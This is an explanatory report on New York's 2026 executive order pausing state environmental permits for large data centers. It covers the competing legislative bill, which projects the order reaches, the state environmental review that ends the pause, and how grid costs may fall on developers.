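Hochul also faced growing pressure from her own side. In early July, New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill signed three energy bills, one of which created a separate rate-setting process for data centers. Environmental advocates cited this as an example in a July 10 release, readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), in which Liz Moran of the legal group Earthjustice said it was "up to the governor to take action". On July 13, more than 100 groups wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill immediately, according to Food & Water Watch's *100+ Groups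 to Gov. Hochul* (2026). She signed the order the next day. The letter can hardly have caused it, since an order with detailed instructions for several agencies takes more than a day to prepare, but the campaign as a whole may well have.

In 2024, as in 2026, Hochul used her executive powers a few months before an election to pause something many voters disliked. That June, she indefinitely paused congestion pricing, a toll on drivers entering the busiest part of Manhattan, weeks before it was due to start. She cited the cost of living, but critics thought she was protecting Democratic candidates in the suburbs. Days after the November election, she revived the toll at $9 instead of $15.

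The comparison with 2024 is suggestive but limited, because Hochul then held up a policy the legislature had authorized, whereas in 2026 she adopted part of a bill it had just passed. The more telling part of the 2024 episode was her reversal after the election. She had not repeated that by early December 2026, when the order remained in force after her re-election in November. If she lets the pause end early, a quick environmental review would be the least conspicuous way to do it, which helps explain why campaigners are watching the review closely.

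### What sponsors and environmental groups said

Almost every environmental group that responded welcomed the order, and most also asked for the bill. In *Governor Hochul*, Food & Water Watch told its supporters that the order was a "huge step forward" and that the legislature had passed an "even stronger measure". The Alliance for Green Economy, in *Governor Hochul Signs First In Nation Pause on Data Center Permits*, called the order a meaningful step to protect "some communities" and said the bill would protect more. Julie Tighe, president of the New York League of Conservation Voters, gave one of the warmest responses, calling the order "a thoughtful step" that created time to set strong guardrails. She accepted that AI and its data centers were "here to stay".

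Kelles gave the most specific list of what the order left out. The bill's study would cover electronic waste, farmland and public health, which the order does not name. Its 20 MW threshold would include facilities that she believes can still do significant economic and environmental harm. The bill would also require separate rates for large data centers, while the order only directs DPS to consider ways to protect customers, such as a Grid Acceleration Fund. NYC-DSA's *Responsible Data Center Development Act Phone Relay* (2026), from the city's branch of the Democratic Socialists of America, also put rates first, followed by renewable energy and prevailing wages.

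The missing rate class looks like the most serious omission, since Hochul justified the order partly by the risk to household bills. But the state could fill this gap without the bill. Existing law lets utilities create rate classes based on how much power customers use and what they use it for, subject to PSC approval, and the commission has a proceeding open on terms for data centers. The bill would require utilities to create the missing class, but it gives them until June 2030 to put the new rates fully in force, so a determined commission could have rates in place sooner.

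The renewable shares would be harder to replace. The order mentions only that data centers might have to support new clean energy, a much smaller commitment than a legal requirement to reach 90 percent renewable energy by 2040. Tighe asked the state to "hyperscale" its investment in renewable energy, transmission and storage, which the order does not do.

### Was New York first?

Hochul's office and most news reports called the order the first statewide data center moratorium in the country. WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) noted that Maine would have been first if Governor Janet Mills had not vetoed its moratorium. No state's ban had taken effect by July 1, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, cited by Hughes. The claim is therefore correct for statewide pauses that took effect, though many local governments had acted earlier.

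The order made New York the first state with a moratorium on large data centers, but it did not stop all construction. Before the order, Food & Water Watch had said that signing the bill would make New York the first state with a "complete temporary halt" to new data centers. That overstated the effect of even the bill, which restricts only DEC approvals and spares projects under construction. The order stops less than the bill would. No state had yet enacted a moratorium by statute, so New York could also be the first to do that if Hochul signs the bill.

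### The bill since July

The campaign for the bill continued through the summer. Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Food & Water Watch toured more than a dozen active or proposed data center sites from August 22 to 30, according to her office's *The NY Fights AI Data Centers Tour*. About 200 people gathered in Lansing to ask Hochul to sign the bill, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill*.

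Hochul's long wait does not by itself mean she intends to veto the bill. Lawmakers passed more than 750 bills in 2026, and she had signed only about 175 of them since the session ended, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026). Her office calls for bills in batches and often leaves the contentious ones until late in the year. In 2025, she left a bill on medical aid in dying until mid-December.

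On September 21, Hochul announced new requirements that probably concerned companies that build AI models, some of which also run data centers, and had little to do with permits for buildings. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) described them as transparency, safety and incident reporting requirements for "data center developers and operators", which some readers could mistake for action on the bill. The article's link names the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

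When NYC-DSA members called Hochul's office in late October, one noted that a staffer would not say where she stood on the bill. After the election, Gonzalez argued that the results had strengthened the case for more safeguards, according to *Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer* (2026). The environmental coalition NY Renews congratulated Hochul on her victory and asked her to sign the bill before the end of the year, along with two others, on solar panels and deaths from extreme heat.

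On December 2, more than 100 people joined Gonzalez in Manhattan to urge Hochul to sign the bill, according to a Food & Water Watch release that Targeted News Service carried. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill was still on its way to the governor's desk that day. Once the legislature formally delivers it, the state constitution gives Hochul ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. If she does neither while the legislature is in session, it becomes law.

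New York's legislature could in theory override a veto with the votes of two-thirds of all members in each house, or 42 senators and 100 Assembly members. The bill passed with 44 votes in the Senate and 102 in the Assembly. But the legislature very rarely overrides a governor, and supporters would have to bring lawmakers back to Albany before their terms end on December 31 and lose no more than two votes in either house.

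Her office's remark about working through the bill with legislative leaders suggests she could also sign it on the understanding that they will amend it in 2027. They should agree easily on a pause, since she has already imposed one, but the 20 MW threshold and the renewable energy requirements would be harder to negotiate.

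## How to tell whether a project is covered

Until Hochul acts on the bill, the order alone decides which data centers must wait for state permits. To find out whether it holds up a particular project, ask five questions in turn:

1. Is the project a data center, as the order defines one?
2. Can it consume 50 MW or more?
3. Is its main use something other than manufacturing, research, education or medical care?
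4. Does it need a discretionary permit from DEC?
5. Is the permit application new, or had DEC not yet found it complete before July 14, 2026?

The project has to wait only if every answer is yes. Some of the order's wording is vague, and DEC does not appear to have published guidance on it, so a few kinds of project may or may not be covered.

### Is it a data center?

A law firm's alert, Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *New York’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026), quotes the definition in full. It begins with a facility, or a group of facilities "on the same site or contiguous sites", that houses servers or other computing or telecommunications equipment for handling data. It then lists three characteristics of that equipment:

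- It is in a facility with uninterruptible power supplies, specialized cooling for dense computing, or cybersecurity systems.
- It provides data storage, cloud computing or content delivery to customers, to the owner's internal operations or to affiliated businesses.
- It consumes or can consume 50 MW or more.

The word "and" before the last item in the order's definition suggests that a site needs all three. Nearly any large computing site has the first, since cybersecurity systems alone are enough. The second is easier to dispute. For example, the owner of a cryptocurrency mine could argue that performing calculations to earn coins is not storage, cloud computing or content delivery. Several of the local moratoria name cryptocurrency mines separately, but the order's definition does not. A company that trains AI models on its own machines has a weaker case, because the definition includes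 computing for internal operations.

### Can it consume 50 MW?

The words "can consume" mean that capacity counts as well as actual use, so a center with 60 MW of equipment is over the 50 MW threshold even if it normally runs at 45 MW. Law firms' paraphrases differ. Barclay Damon's *Effective Immediately* (2026) refers to a "peak load" of 50 MW or more, while Cuddy & Feder describes centers that need at least 50 MW continuously. A continuous requirement is hard to reconcile with "can". Peak load is closer, but a site's highest expected demand may still be lower than what its equipment could draw. It is unclear whether DEC would measure capacity from the utility agreement, the electrical equipment or the developer's plans.

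It is also unclear what counts toward the 50 MW. Grammatically, the threshold applies to the servers, "associated components" and other computing equipment, not to the building. Trinity Consultants reads it that way, as equipment that consumes 50 MW. On this narrow reading, a site with 45 MW of servers and 12 MW of cooling would not be covered unless the chillers counted as "associated components". Most law firms apply the threshold to the data center as a whole. That fits the order's purpose better, because the grid has to supply the chillers too, and a developer would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading.

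Generating power on site does not bring a project under the threshold, because the definition is based on how much power a site consumes, wherever that power comes from. A 100 MW data center that ran entirely on its own gas turbines would still count, and the turbines would make the data center more likely to need an air permit.

Dividing a campus into smaller buildings does not exempt it from the moratorium. The order treats a group of facilities on contiguous sites as one data center, as Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out. Because the definition does not mention ownership, a literal reading could combine the facilities of two unrelated companies on neighboring lots, though a court might be reluctant to let one company's plans delay another's. It is also unclear from the definition whether lots separated by a public road are contiguous.

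Projects built in phases are harder to judge. Suppose a developer applies for one 40 MW building on land with room for three more. The developer could argue that the site cannot consume 50 MW until more buildings go up. DEC could answer that the project is the whole campus. New York DEC's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 6 § 621.3* requires an applicant to submit all of a project's DEC applications at the same time or show good cause not to, and SEQRA's rules discourage splitting one project into separate reviews. State law, as published by the New York State Senate, also allows DEC to review all phases together, but only at the applicant's request, and a developer trying to stay below 50 MW is unlikely to ask. The argument for counting later phases is strong if they appear in the site plan or the request for grid power, and weak if the developer only owns spare land.

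### Is its main use exempt?

The order does not cover facilities "primarily used for" manufacturing, research, education or medical care. According to ISOC LIVE's clause-by-clause summary, *New York State E.O. 62*, research includes quantum computing and biomedical research. Education includes accredited New York colleges and universities "to the extent they are engaging in academic research", as well as Empire AI, the state's AI research consortium.

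The research exemption is the one developers are most likely to test, because companies can describe much commercial AI work as research. TeraWulf did so in *Cayuga Data Campus* (2025), its zoning appeal for the Lansing site. It submitted a letter from Fluidstack, a tenant at its Lake Mariner campus, to show that the data centers there were used exclusively for "dedicated research compute", including training AI models. If that counted as research under the order, the exemption would cover much of the industry Hochul meant to pause. Lansing's zoning board rejected the research argument, but it was interpreting a town code, so its ruling does not bind DEC.

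The order's examples of research suggest a narrower meaning, closer to scientific work than to product development. But they are only examples, and Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* describes the term as "defined broadly".

For a site with several uses, the order's test is the building's primary use. Phillips Lytle describes the exemption as covering data centers that "support" manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A cloud company whose customers were mostly hospitals might meet that description, but it would have more trouble meeting the order's test because the building's primary use would be selling computing services.

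### Does it need a discretionary DEC permit?

DEC reviews individual regulated activities rather than entire projects. *DEP's Oversight of Data Center Development* (2026) describes the same approach in Pennsylvania, where the Department of Environmental Protection reviews these activities and "not the project as a whole".

The order does not affect ministerial approvals, which an agency must give to anyone who meets fixed conditions. The table lists the DEC approvals that a large data center is most likely to need.

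| Activity | What triggers a DEC approval | Does the order pause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Backup generators | Emissions high enough for a Title V permit, or use beyond emergencies | Yes for individual air permits, no for registrations |
| On-site power plant | Engines or turbines above small size limits | Yes for individual air permits |
| Taking water from a lake, river or well | A system able to withdraw 100,000 gallons a day | Yes |
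| Buying public water | New mains into a new service area, or some bulk sales of 10,000 gallons a day or more | Unclear, because the water supplier applies |
| Discharging cooling water or wastewater | Any discharge to state waters | Yes for individual permits, no for coverage under an existing general permit |
| Stormwater from construction | Disturbing an acre or more of land | Probably not, if a general permit covers the site |
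| Building in or beside a wetland | Work in a regulated freshwater wetland or its buffer | Yes |
| Crossing or altering a stream | Disturbing the bed or banks of a protected stream | Yes |

New York DEC's *Exempt activities* exempts emergency generators from state air permits at any site that does not need a Title V permit. The exemption covers generators that run only when normal power fails, and for no more than 500 hours a year including tests. But under New York DEC's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. Tit. 6 §§ 201-3.1*, emissions from exempt generators still count when DEC decides whether the site needs a Title V permit. A data center that backed up 50 MW with 2.5 MW diesel generators would need 20 of them, so their combined emissions could be large.

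Generators also lose the exemption if the owner runs them for "peak shaving" or demand response, which means using them to reduce the site's draw on the grid when demand is high. Under the order, DPS must consider requiring data centers to take part in demand response. A center that used its diesel generators for this would need an air approval it might otherwise have avoided. Fuel cells that run on hydrogen, natural gas or methane are on the same list of exemptions, so a developer may be able to use them to generate power on site without an individual air permit.

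New York DEC's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 6 § 601.2* sets a low threshold for water, 100,000 gallons a day, based on the most a system could withdraw rather than what it normally does. The estimate of 5 million gallons a day for a hyperscale center is 50 times that. A developer who connects to a public water system usually doesn't have to apply, but the supplier may have to. New York DEC's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 6 § 601.6* requires a permit when a large supplier extends mains into a new area, and for some commercial bulk sales. The order pauses applications "for the construction or expansion of a data center", which may not cover a town's application to extend a water main, even if a data center is the only reason for it.

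Stormwater is the most important item in the table because almost every large project needs a stormwater permit. A one-story center of 150,000 square feet covers about 3.4 acres, not counting parking or a substation. Davis Wright Tremaine lists stormwater among the permits that the order may pause, which would leave very few large projects outside the order. Hodgson Russ and Davis Polk treat coverage under an existing general permit as ministerial and therefore still available. Their reading seems better for an ordinary site. A site that cannot meet the general permit's conditions needs an individual permit, which the order would pause.

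Some older projects can be built without a freshwater wetlands permit for now. New York DEC (2025) delayed its new wetlands rules for projects that had already passed certain environmental reviews or received site plan approval, if their land had not needed a permit before 2025. The delay ends on January 1, 2027, for minor projects and July 1, 2028, for major ones. New York DEC's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 6 § 621.4* lists a separate type of permit for work on the bed or banks of a protected stream.

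The order does not cover federal permits, according to Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). This may not help a developer who wants to fill a wetland, because the federal permit normally requires a water quality certification from DEC.

### Had DEC found the application complete?

An application is complete once DEC has accepted it for review, even if DEC has not approved it. The applicant must supply plans, a map and, where relevant, information on greenhouse gas emissions. Usually, the agency in charge of the SEQRA review must also have either found that the project will have no significant environmental effects or accepted a draft environmental impact statement for public review. A developer could therefore have spent years on a large data center and still had an incomplete application in July 2026.

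According to ISOC LIVE's summary, DEC must hold any application that it "has not determined to be complete before the date of the order". The order is dated July 14, so an application avoids the hold only if DEC found it complete by July 13.

The outcome is less clear for an application on which DEC missed its deadline. New York DEC's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 6 § 621.6* gives the department 15 days, or 60 for some types of permit, to tell an applicant whether an application is complete. If DEC does not send a notice in time, the application is "deemed complete". New York State's *N.Y. Environmental Conservation Law Section 70-0109* contains the same default. For example, if a developer applied for a permit with the 15-day deadline on June 20 and had heard nothing by July 14, the law would deem the application complete even though DEC had made no determination.

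The order's wording suggests that the application must wait. The governor's press release, reproduced in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, favors the developer because it describes the pause as covering permits "not already deemed complete". An executive order normally outweighs the press release about it, but the developer could still credibly argue that the application can proceed. Carter Ledyard & Milburn advises owners to confirm in writing whether their application was deemed complete in time.

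The cut-off also applies to each application separately. A project whose air permit application was complete could still be blocked if it later needed a wetlands permit. Davis Wright Tremaine tells developers to check whether later changes to a project might require more environmental review.

Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* reads the order as temporarily barring environmental reviews of individual data centers. That seems too broad. A town planning board that leads the SEQRA review is deciding on a local approval, which the order doesn't restrict, so the board can proceed. Its review could also help the developer complete a DEC application, though DEC would still have to hold the application until the state's own review ends.

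### Projects already under construction

Unlike the bill, the order holds up new discretionary permits even for projects under construction, though permits that DEC has already issued remain valid.

It is less clear whether the moratorium covers permit renewals. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, argue that nothing in the text extends the pause to renewals for ongoing construction. They also warn that DEC may take a broader view, and they advise clients to ask. Their reading is strongest for a permit to operate existing equipment, since renewing it doesn't involve building or expanding anything. It is weaker for a permit that the developer needs to finish the building, because an application to renew that permit is, in a fairly plain sense, an application for the construction of a data center.

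### What DEC can make applicants disclose

Before DEC finds any application complete, it may require the applicant to state in writing whether the application "relates to or involves" building or operating a data center. Kosek and Lee think this provision is chiefly what extends the Order's reach. Without it, a developer could apply for a wetlands permit for an industrial park, or a separate company could apply to build a power plant, and neither application would need to mention the data center it served. DEC's application rules make a knowingly false written statement a crime.

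The pause applies only to construction and expansion, but the question DEC may ask also covers operating a data center. An owner renewing an operating permit might therefore have to answer yes and still be entitled to a decision. DEC isn't required to ask, and if it doesn't, an application that never mentions a data center could be approved despite the pause.

### Six invented cases

A stand-alone 49 MW site can go ahead if 49 MW is the most the entire site can use. If the figure covers only the servers, cooling would probably push the site over the 50 MW threshold. A site with 60 MW of equipment would still be covered even if the developer promised to run it at 49 MW. Davis Polk suggests that clients consider shrinking projects to below 50 MW, but Foley & Lardner points out that those projects could still be covered if Hochul and the legislature agree on a 20 MW threshold.

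Two adjoining 30 MW buildings have to wait if they need discretionary permits, because together they can consume 60 MW. If the first already has its permits, it can open, and only the second has to wait. The definition has no clear exception for buildings with separate owners, though those owners could fairly object to being counted together.

The 40 MW site that wants to expand to 70 MW probably has to wait as well, though its existing 40 MW can keep running. The order covers expansions and counts everything on the site, and the finished site could consume 70 MW. Its owner could still argue that neither the existing center nor the 30 MW addition is large enough to be a "data center" under the order. Such a dispute may well arise, since the cryptocurrency mining company Greenidge, now called Vulcan, has asked for another 200 MW from the grid to become a data center, according to Gothamist's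 *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*.

A 300 MW project, six times the threshold, can proceed if DEC found its application complete by July 13. DEC can still refuse the permit or attach conditions. When there is no public hearing, the law normally gives DEC 90 days to decide, which would have ended by October 11, 2026. That period pauses while DEC waits for another agency's final environmental impact statement. Any permit for which DEC had no complete application by July 13 would still be on hold.

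A university's 120 MW machine is exempt, regardless of its size, if the university uses it mainly for academic research. If the university leased 70 MW to a technology company for commercial work, most of the machine would no longer serve an exempt purpose, and the exemption would probably fail. The university could argue that the words "to the extent" still exempt its own 50 MW, but that share alone would still reach the threshold.

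A 60 MW project that needs only local approvals can go ahead, because DEC has no permit application to put on hold. To avoid needing more than local approvals, the project would have to buy its water, discharge to a public sewer, avoid wetlands and streams, qualify for the general stormwater permit and keep its generators out of the Title V program. A few sites may meet all these conditions, most likely in cities or on old industrial land. Hodgson Russ warns that even local approvals may be hard to get while nobody knows what requirements will follow from the state's review.

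### Is it a halt or a ban?

News reports on the day of the order made it sound like a ban on building. The Associated Press' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that the state "will block new large data centers", and The Real Deal's headline was *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center construction* (2026). Lawyers were mostly more careful. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* states that the order "does not prohibit data center development". Cullen and Dykman's *New York Becomes the First State to Impose a Moratorium* (2026) states that the order "effectively bans" new hyperscale centers, but adds in a footnote that it is not an absolute prohibition.

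*Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026) describes the order most accurately, as a pause on "certain state environmental permits". The order is not a ban, because a developer who already holds every necessary permit can start building immediately. "Halt" is a fair word for its effect on new projects of 50 MW or more that need a discretionary permit, which probably include most of the large proposals in the state. The difference matters most to residents of a town with a proposal before its planning board. If they think the order is a ban, they may assume that the state has stopped the project and miss the hearing at which the board could approve it.

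## The environmental review that ends the pause

The pause lasts until DPS submits its final GEIS and findings. By early December 2026, nearly five months into the pause, the state had published only a draft scope, which is the plan for what the GEIS will study. The review is part of the PSC's existing case on how large loads connect to the grid, and critics argue that this placement has made the review too narrow.

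### Is there a deadline?

Hochul's office expects the review to take up to a year, and most news coverage treated that as a limit. The Associated Press reported that the state would block large data centers "for up to a year", and Randolph (2026) wrote in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* that officials had the same period to work out how to measure the centers' effects. Lawyers read the order differently. Foley & Lardner and the Association of Towns find no fixed deadline in it. Cullen and Dykman write that the GEIS "could take up to one year". Kosek and Lee contradict themselves, writing first that DPS must submit the final statement within 12 months and later that the one-year figure is "a target".

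The evidence favors reading the 12 months for the GEIS as a target rather than a deadline. DLA Piper and Davis Wright Tremaine both describe a pause that lasts until DPS finishes, and neither gives a date. The order does require a separate DEC report on water withdrawals within one year, by July 14, 2027, and Kosek and Lee may have applied that deadline to the GEIS by mistake. Even if they are right about the 12 months, permits would stay on hold until DPS submits its documents, however late.

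If DPS finished first, DEC could resume issuing water withdrawal permits to data centers before completing its own report on withdrawals. A developer who gets a permit early might then avoid conditions that the report later recommends. The order's preamble, as ISOC LIVE summarizes it, cites growing competition for clean fresh water and the importance of reusing water.

### The steps and how long they take

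SEQRA's regulations set the order of the steps but few minimum durations. The longest minimum is 30 days, for public comment on the draft GEIS.

| Step | Minimum time | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal finding that a full review is needed | None | Done |
| Draft scope and public comment on it | No set length | Comments closed on November 4 |
| Final scope | None | Apparently not yet issued |
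| Draft GEIS | None | Not yet published |
| Public comment on the draft GEIS | 30 days | Not yet started |
| Public hearing | 14 days' notice; comments stay open for at least 10 days afterward | Not yet held |
| Final GEIS | None | Not yet published |
| Findings statement | 10 days after the final GEIS | Not yet issued |

SEQRA normally lets the agency decide whether to hold a hearing, but the order requires at least one. In principle, DPS could go from a published draft to findings in about 40 days. Writing the draft and answering the comments will take most of the time, and SEQRA sets no minimum period for either.

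The regulations also set some maximum times. An agency should issue the final scope within 60 days of receiving the draft scope. It should issue the final statement within 45 days after the hearing or 60 days after filing the draft statement, whichever is later, but it can extend this deadline if it needs more time to do the work properly. The deadline for the final scope has probably passed already, but missing it mainly allows a private applicant to go ahead with its own draft statement, and this review has no private applicant.

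### What the state has done since July

The order gave DPS 60 days, until September 12, to start a proceeding on the effects of connecting large data centers, according to Thompson Hine. DPS used the PSC's open case. On September 17, the PSC issued the draft scope and a finding that the proposed action could significantly affect the environment, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026).

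The public originally had until October 20 to comment. On October 16, Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for 120 days and five public hearings. Krueger said that if you ask average New Yorkers whether they know they can comment on the document, "they'll look at you like you have three heads", according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). The state extended the deadline by about two weeks, to November 4, the day after the election.

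SEQRA's regulations let people raise new issues after the final scope is set if they explain in writing why the issues matter and why nobody raised them sooner, but the agency then has much more freedom to ignore them. The legislators also warned in their release that the GEIS cannot examine anything the final scope leaves out, which slightly overstates the limit.

The PSC held a technical conference on October 28 while environmental groups rallied outside to call for public hearings. Presenters assumed that fossil fuels would power new data centers until 2035 or 2040, according to Earthjustice's release *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (readMedia, 2026). On November 16, Earthjustice asked the PSC for a second conference, on renewable power.

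The review was still under way on December 1 (*New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush*, 2026). DPS does not appear to have published a timetable for the remaining steps or named an outside consultant to write the GEIS.

### What the review will cover

The order names five subjects for the GEIS: energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise, and disproportionate effects on disadvantaged communities. The draft scope adds many others, including farmland, wildlife, floodplains, historic sites, traffic, odor, lighting, public health, and community character. The GEIS would also assess whether the proposed changes fit the state's climate law, and would cover the effects of building a data center separately from those of running it.

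The draft scope covers two topics that Kelles had found missing from the order, farmland and public health. Electronic waste still seems to be missing, at least from published accounts of the draft. The bill would require DEC to report how much of each type of electronic waste data centers produce, how they dispose of it, and how much more to expect.

The bill's study would also be more specific on the subjects that both reviews share. According to the text published by the New York State Legislature, DEC would have to:

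- count the state's data centers and give their acreage and their average and peak demand
- report how much discounted or subsidized electricity they use
- measure the temperature of the water they take in and discharge
- analyze the loss of prime farmland by soil type
- assess the effects on disadvantaged communities and Indigenous nations within ten miles
- recommend new laws and regulations

DEC may have to do this study as well. On December 4, Hochul published an op-ed about data centers, and Earthjustice's *AI Data Centers Must Bring Their Own NEW, RENEWABLE Energy* (2026) applauded her for "indicating she will sign" the bill. Hodgson Russ predicted in July that she would probably veto it. If she signs it without changes, DPS and DEC will write two overlapping studies on different schedules, unless she and the legislature agree to combine them.

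### Is the scope too narrow?

The draft lists noise, air pollution and water. Campaigners at the October rally therefore misdescribed its contents when they said, according to readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026), that the plan neglected all three and looked only at whether the grid could handle data centers. A form letter in the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Protect New York from Data Center Threats* similarly states that the plan leaves out the effects of building and operating data centers.

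The 24 groups that wrote to the PSC on November 4 made a better argument, which readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026) summarizes. They asked the PSC to study all the effects of data centers, "not just those from interconnection reforms". The scope matters because an environmental impact statement covers the effects of a particular government action. If the action is a new set of rules for connecting to the grid, the GEIS could include a chapter on noise with the correct conclusion that the rules would hardly change how noisy data centers are. A town would learn very little from that chapter about the noise from a 300 MW center.

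The dispute over the "no action" scenario comes from the same problem. SEQRA requires a comparison with what would happen if the agency did nothing, which the draft scope takes to mean that companies keep building data centers without new protections. The groups want a scenario with no new or expanded data centers. The PSC's version is the usual one for a change in rules, since the industry would keep growing without the new rules. But Hochul justified the pause by saying the state needed to understand how data centers affect it, and only a comparison with no new data centers would show their full effect. SEQRA allows the PSC to include both scenarios.

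The groups also asked the PSC to define the roles of DEC and the Department of Health. DPS has expertise in utilities, and the order requires it to work with DEC, but the groups say the draft does not explain how either department will take part. They want the GEIS to consider a mandatory state permit for every new or expanding data center, because some very large ones can avoid state permits altogether. Such a permit would probably need a new law.

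New York City made similar points more diplomatically. It asked for clarifications so that the PSC could take the "hard look" at environmental effects that SEQRA requires. Under that standard, courts ask whether an agency identified the relevant problems, examined them thoroughly and explained its decision. A GEIS that fails the test is open to challenge, but the pause would already be over by then, and it is unclear whether a court that rejected the GEIS would also reinstate the pause.

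### Two earlier pauses in New York

In November 2022, Hochul signed a law that barred DEC for two years from issuing new or renewed air permits to fossil-fuel power plants that supply electricity directly to cryptocurrency mines using "proof of work", an energy-intensive method in which computers race to solve puzzles. The law, which Kelles also sponsored, ordered DEC to prepare a GEIS on the industry. Like the 2026 order, it exempted some applications that companies had already filed, including one for Greenidge's plant on Seneca Lake, the best-known target of the campaign for the law.

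DEC appears not to have finished the study by the time the two-year freeze ended in November 2024. Because the law set a fixed term, the delay did not extend the freeze, and companies could apply for the permits again without any new standards based on the study. The bill has the same weakness, which the order avoids.

Campaigners prefer the precedent of fracking, a method of extracting gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure. In July 2008, Governor David Paterson told DEC to update an older generic review of gas drilling before it issued permits for large-scale fracking. DEC published drafts in 2009 and 2011, and the final statement in May 2015. In its findings that June, DEC prohibited the practice, after a pause of almost seven years under two governors.

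The data center review is unlikely to take that long. The state treated fracking as a possible new industry with disputed health risks, whereas New York already has more than 100 data centers. Hochul has also said she expects to finish the review in a year. But the fracking case shows that such a pause can last for years if a governor is in no hurry. Roger Downs of the Sierra Club's Atlantic Chapter hopes for a similar result, and said at the October rally that a proper review would lead to "consequential protections or necessary prohibitions".

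### Can DPS finish by July 2027?

To issue findings on July 14, 2027, DPS would have to publish the final GEIS by July 4. If it took 45 days to answer public comments, the comment period would have to close by May 20. With the minimum 30 days for comment, the draft would have to come out by April 20. That would leave DPS about four and a half months from early December to settle the scope and write a draft covering more than a dozen subjects.

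DPS could finish by July, since it can reuse evidence from the PSC's case and a generic study can discuss typical sites without measuring conditions at each one. But the schedule leaves almost no room for the longer public process that legislators and environmental groups want. If DPS allowed 120 days for comments on the draft, as the bill would require for DEC's study, it would have to publish the draft by January 20, and it had apparently not settled the scope by early December. A broader scope would make it harder to finish by July.

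The GEIS therefore looks more likely to be finished in the second half of 2027. Hochul's stated goal gives DPS a reason to move quickly, but the bill could reduce that pressure. If she signs it at the end of December 2026, its own pause will run until the end of 2027 anyway, so a GEIS completed in October 2027 would delay most large projects by less than it would under the order alone.

### What happens to the waiting applications

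Applications held during the pause would still need DEC's approval after it ends. DEC would resume processing them by checking whether each one is complete. If the pause ended on July 14, 2027, and DEC used its full 15 or 60 days for that check and 90 days for a decision without a hearing, even a well-prepared application might wait until sometime between late October and mid-December for an answer. DEC does not appear to have announced which applications it would take up first, and a backlog could slow them all.

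The bill might add little to this wait for a project of 50 MW or more. It bars DEC from issuing permits during the year but not from reviewing applications. Once the order's hold ended, DEC could review applications and have decisions ready when the bill's year ran out. A developer could also use that year to hold the host-community hearing the bill requires, with 30 days' notice to residents, if the PSC and DEC had set the requirements for it.

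The GEIS could make later reviews shorter. Under SEQRA's regulations, a project that stays within the conditions and thresholds of a completed GEIS and its findings needs no further environmental review. A project needs a supplemental statement if it might have significant effects that the GEIS did not adequately cover. Developers therefore have a reason to want a broad study too, even though it would take longer. If the GEIS deals mainly with grid connections, most developers will still have to study wetlands, noise and cooling water at their own sites.

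New protections may also not be ready when the pause ends. The state can explain in its findings which measures it prefers, but the PSC would still have to adopt new connection rules, and DEC might have to change its regulations before applying new standards to every data center. In the meantime, DEC can attach conditions to individual permits. DLA Piper expects energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities to receive closer scrutiny in project planning, so a developer who studies those subjects now is less likely to have to redo the work.

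For projects already under contract, Kosek and Lee advise owners and contractors to check the delay terms in their agreements. A contractor might owe damages for finishing late, for example, unless the contract excuses delays caused by government action. Because the pause has no fixed end, a clause that extends the completion date by one year might not be enough.

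## What developers may have to pay

Large data centers will probably cost more to build in New York after the pause than before it. But as of early December 2026, the state had decided very little about what developers will owe. The only figure it had published was a recommended payment to the host community of at least $1 million per megawatt. Charges to protect other electricity customers depend on a Public Service Commission case that is unlikely to produce binding rules before the second half of 2027.

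### How one customer can raise other people's bills

A large new customer can lower everyone else's bills, because much of a utility's spending goes on wires and substations that cost about the same however much power they carry. Other customers' bills fall if the new customer pays more toward those costs than it adds to them, and rise if it pays less.

The simplest cost is for local upgrades, since a data center may need a new substation, transformers and a line to the site. New York's rules already make the customer pay for installing this equipment, under the "beneficiary pays" principle. The principle is harder to apply when one upgrade serves several customers. If the first developer pays for a whole substation, later ones benefit for free, and if the utility spreads the cost, households may pay part of it. For solar arrays and other small generators, the PSC adopted a system in 2021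 that divides the cost among the projects that benefit.

A data center can also create a need for high-voltage transmission lines far from its site. Many customers use those lines, so no single customer is the obvious beneficiary. According to NYISO (2026), one of the main themes of FERC's June order is a concern that the grid operator's current methods do not divide transmission costs in the right proportions.

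Even if a developer pays for every wire, its data center can still raise other customers' bills by adding to demand for electricity. In the wholesale market, the most expensive power plant needed at a given time largely sets the price for all the others, so extra demand raises prices across the market until new plants open. In some upstate towns, municipal utilities get a limited amount of cheap hydropower from the New York Power Authority (NYPA), a state-owned power company. Once customers use more than that, the utility buys costlier power and charges everyone for it, so one cryptocurrency mine could raise every household's bill. In 2018 the PSC let these utilities charge separate rates to customers with very concentrated demand, and its order opening the current case cites those rates as an example of how to protect other customers.

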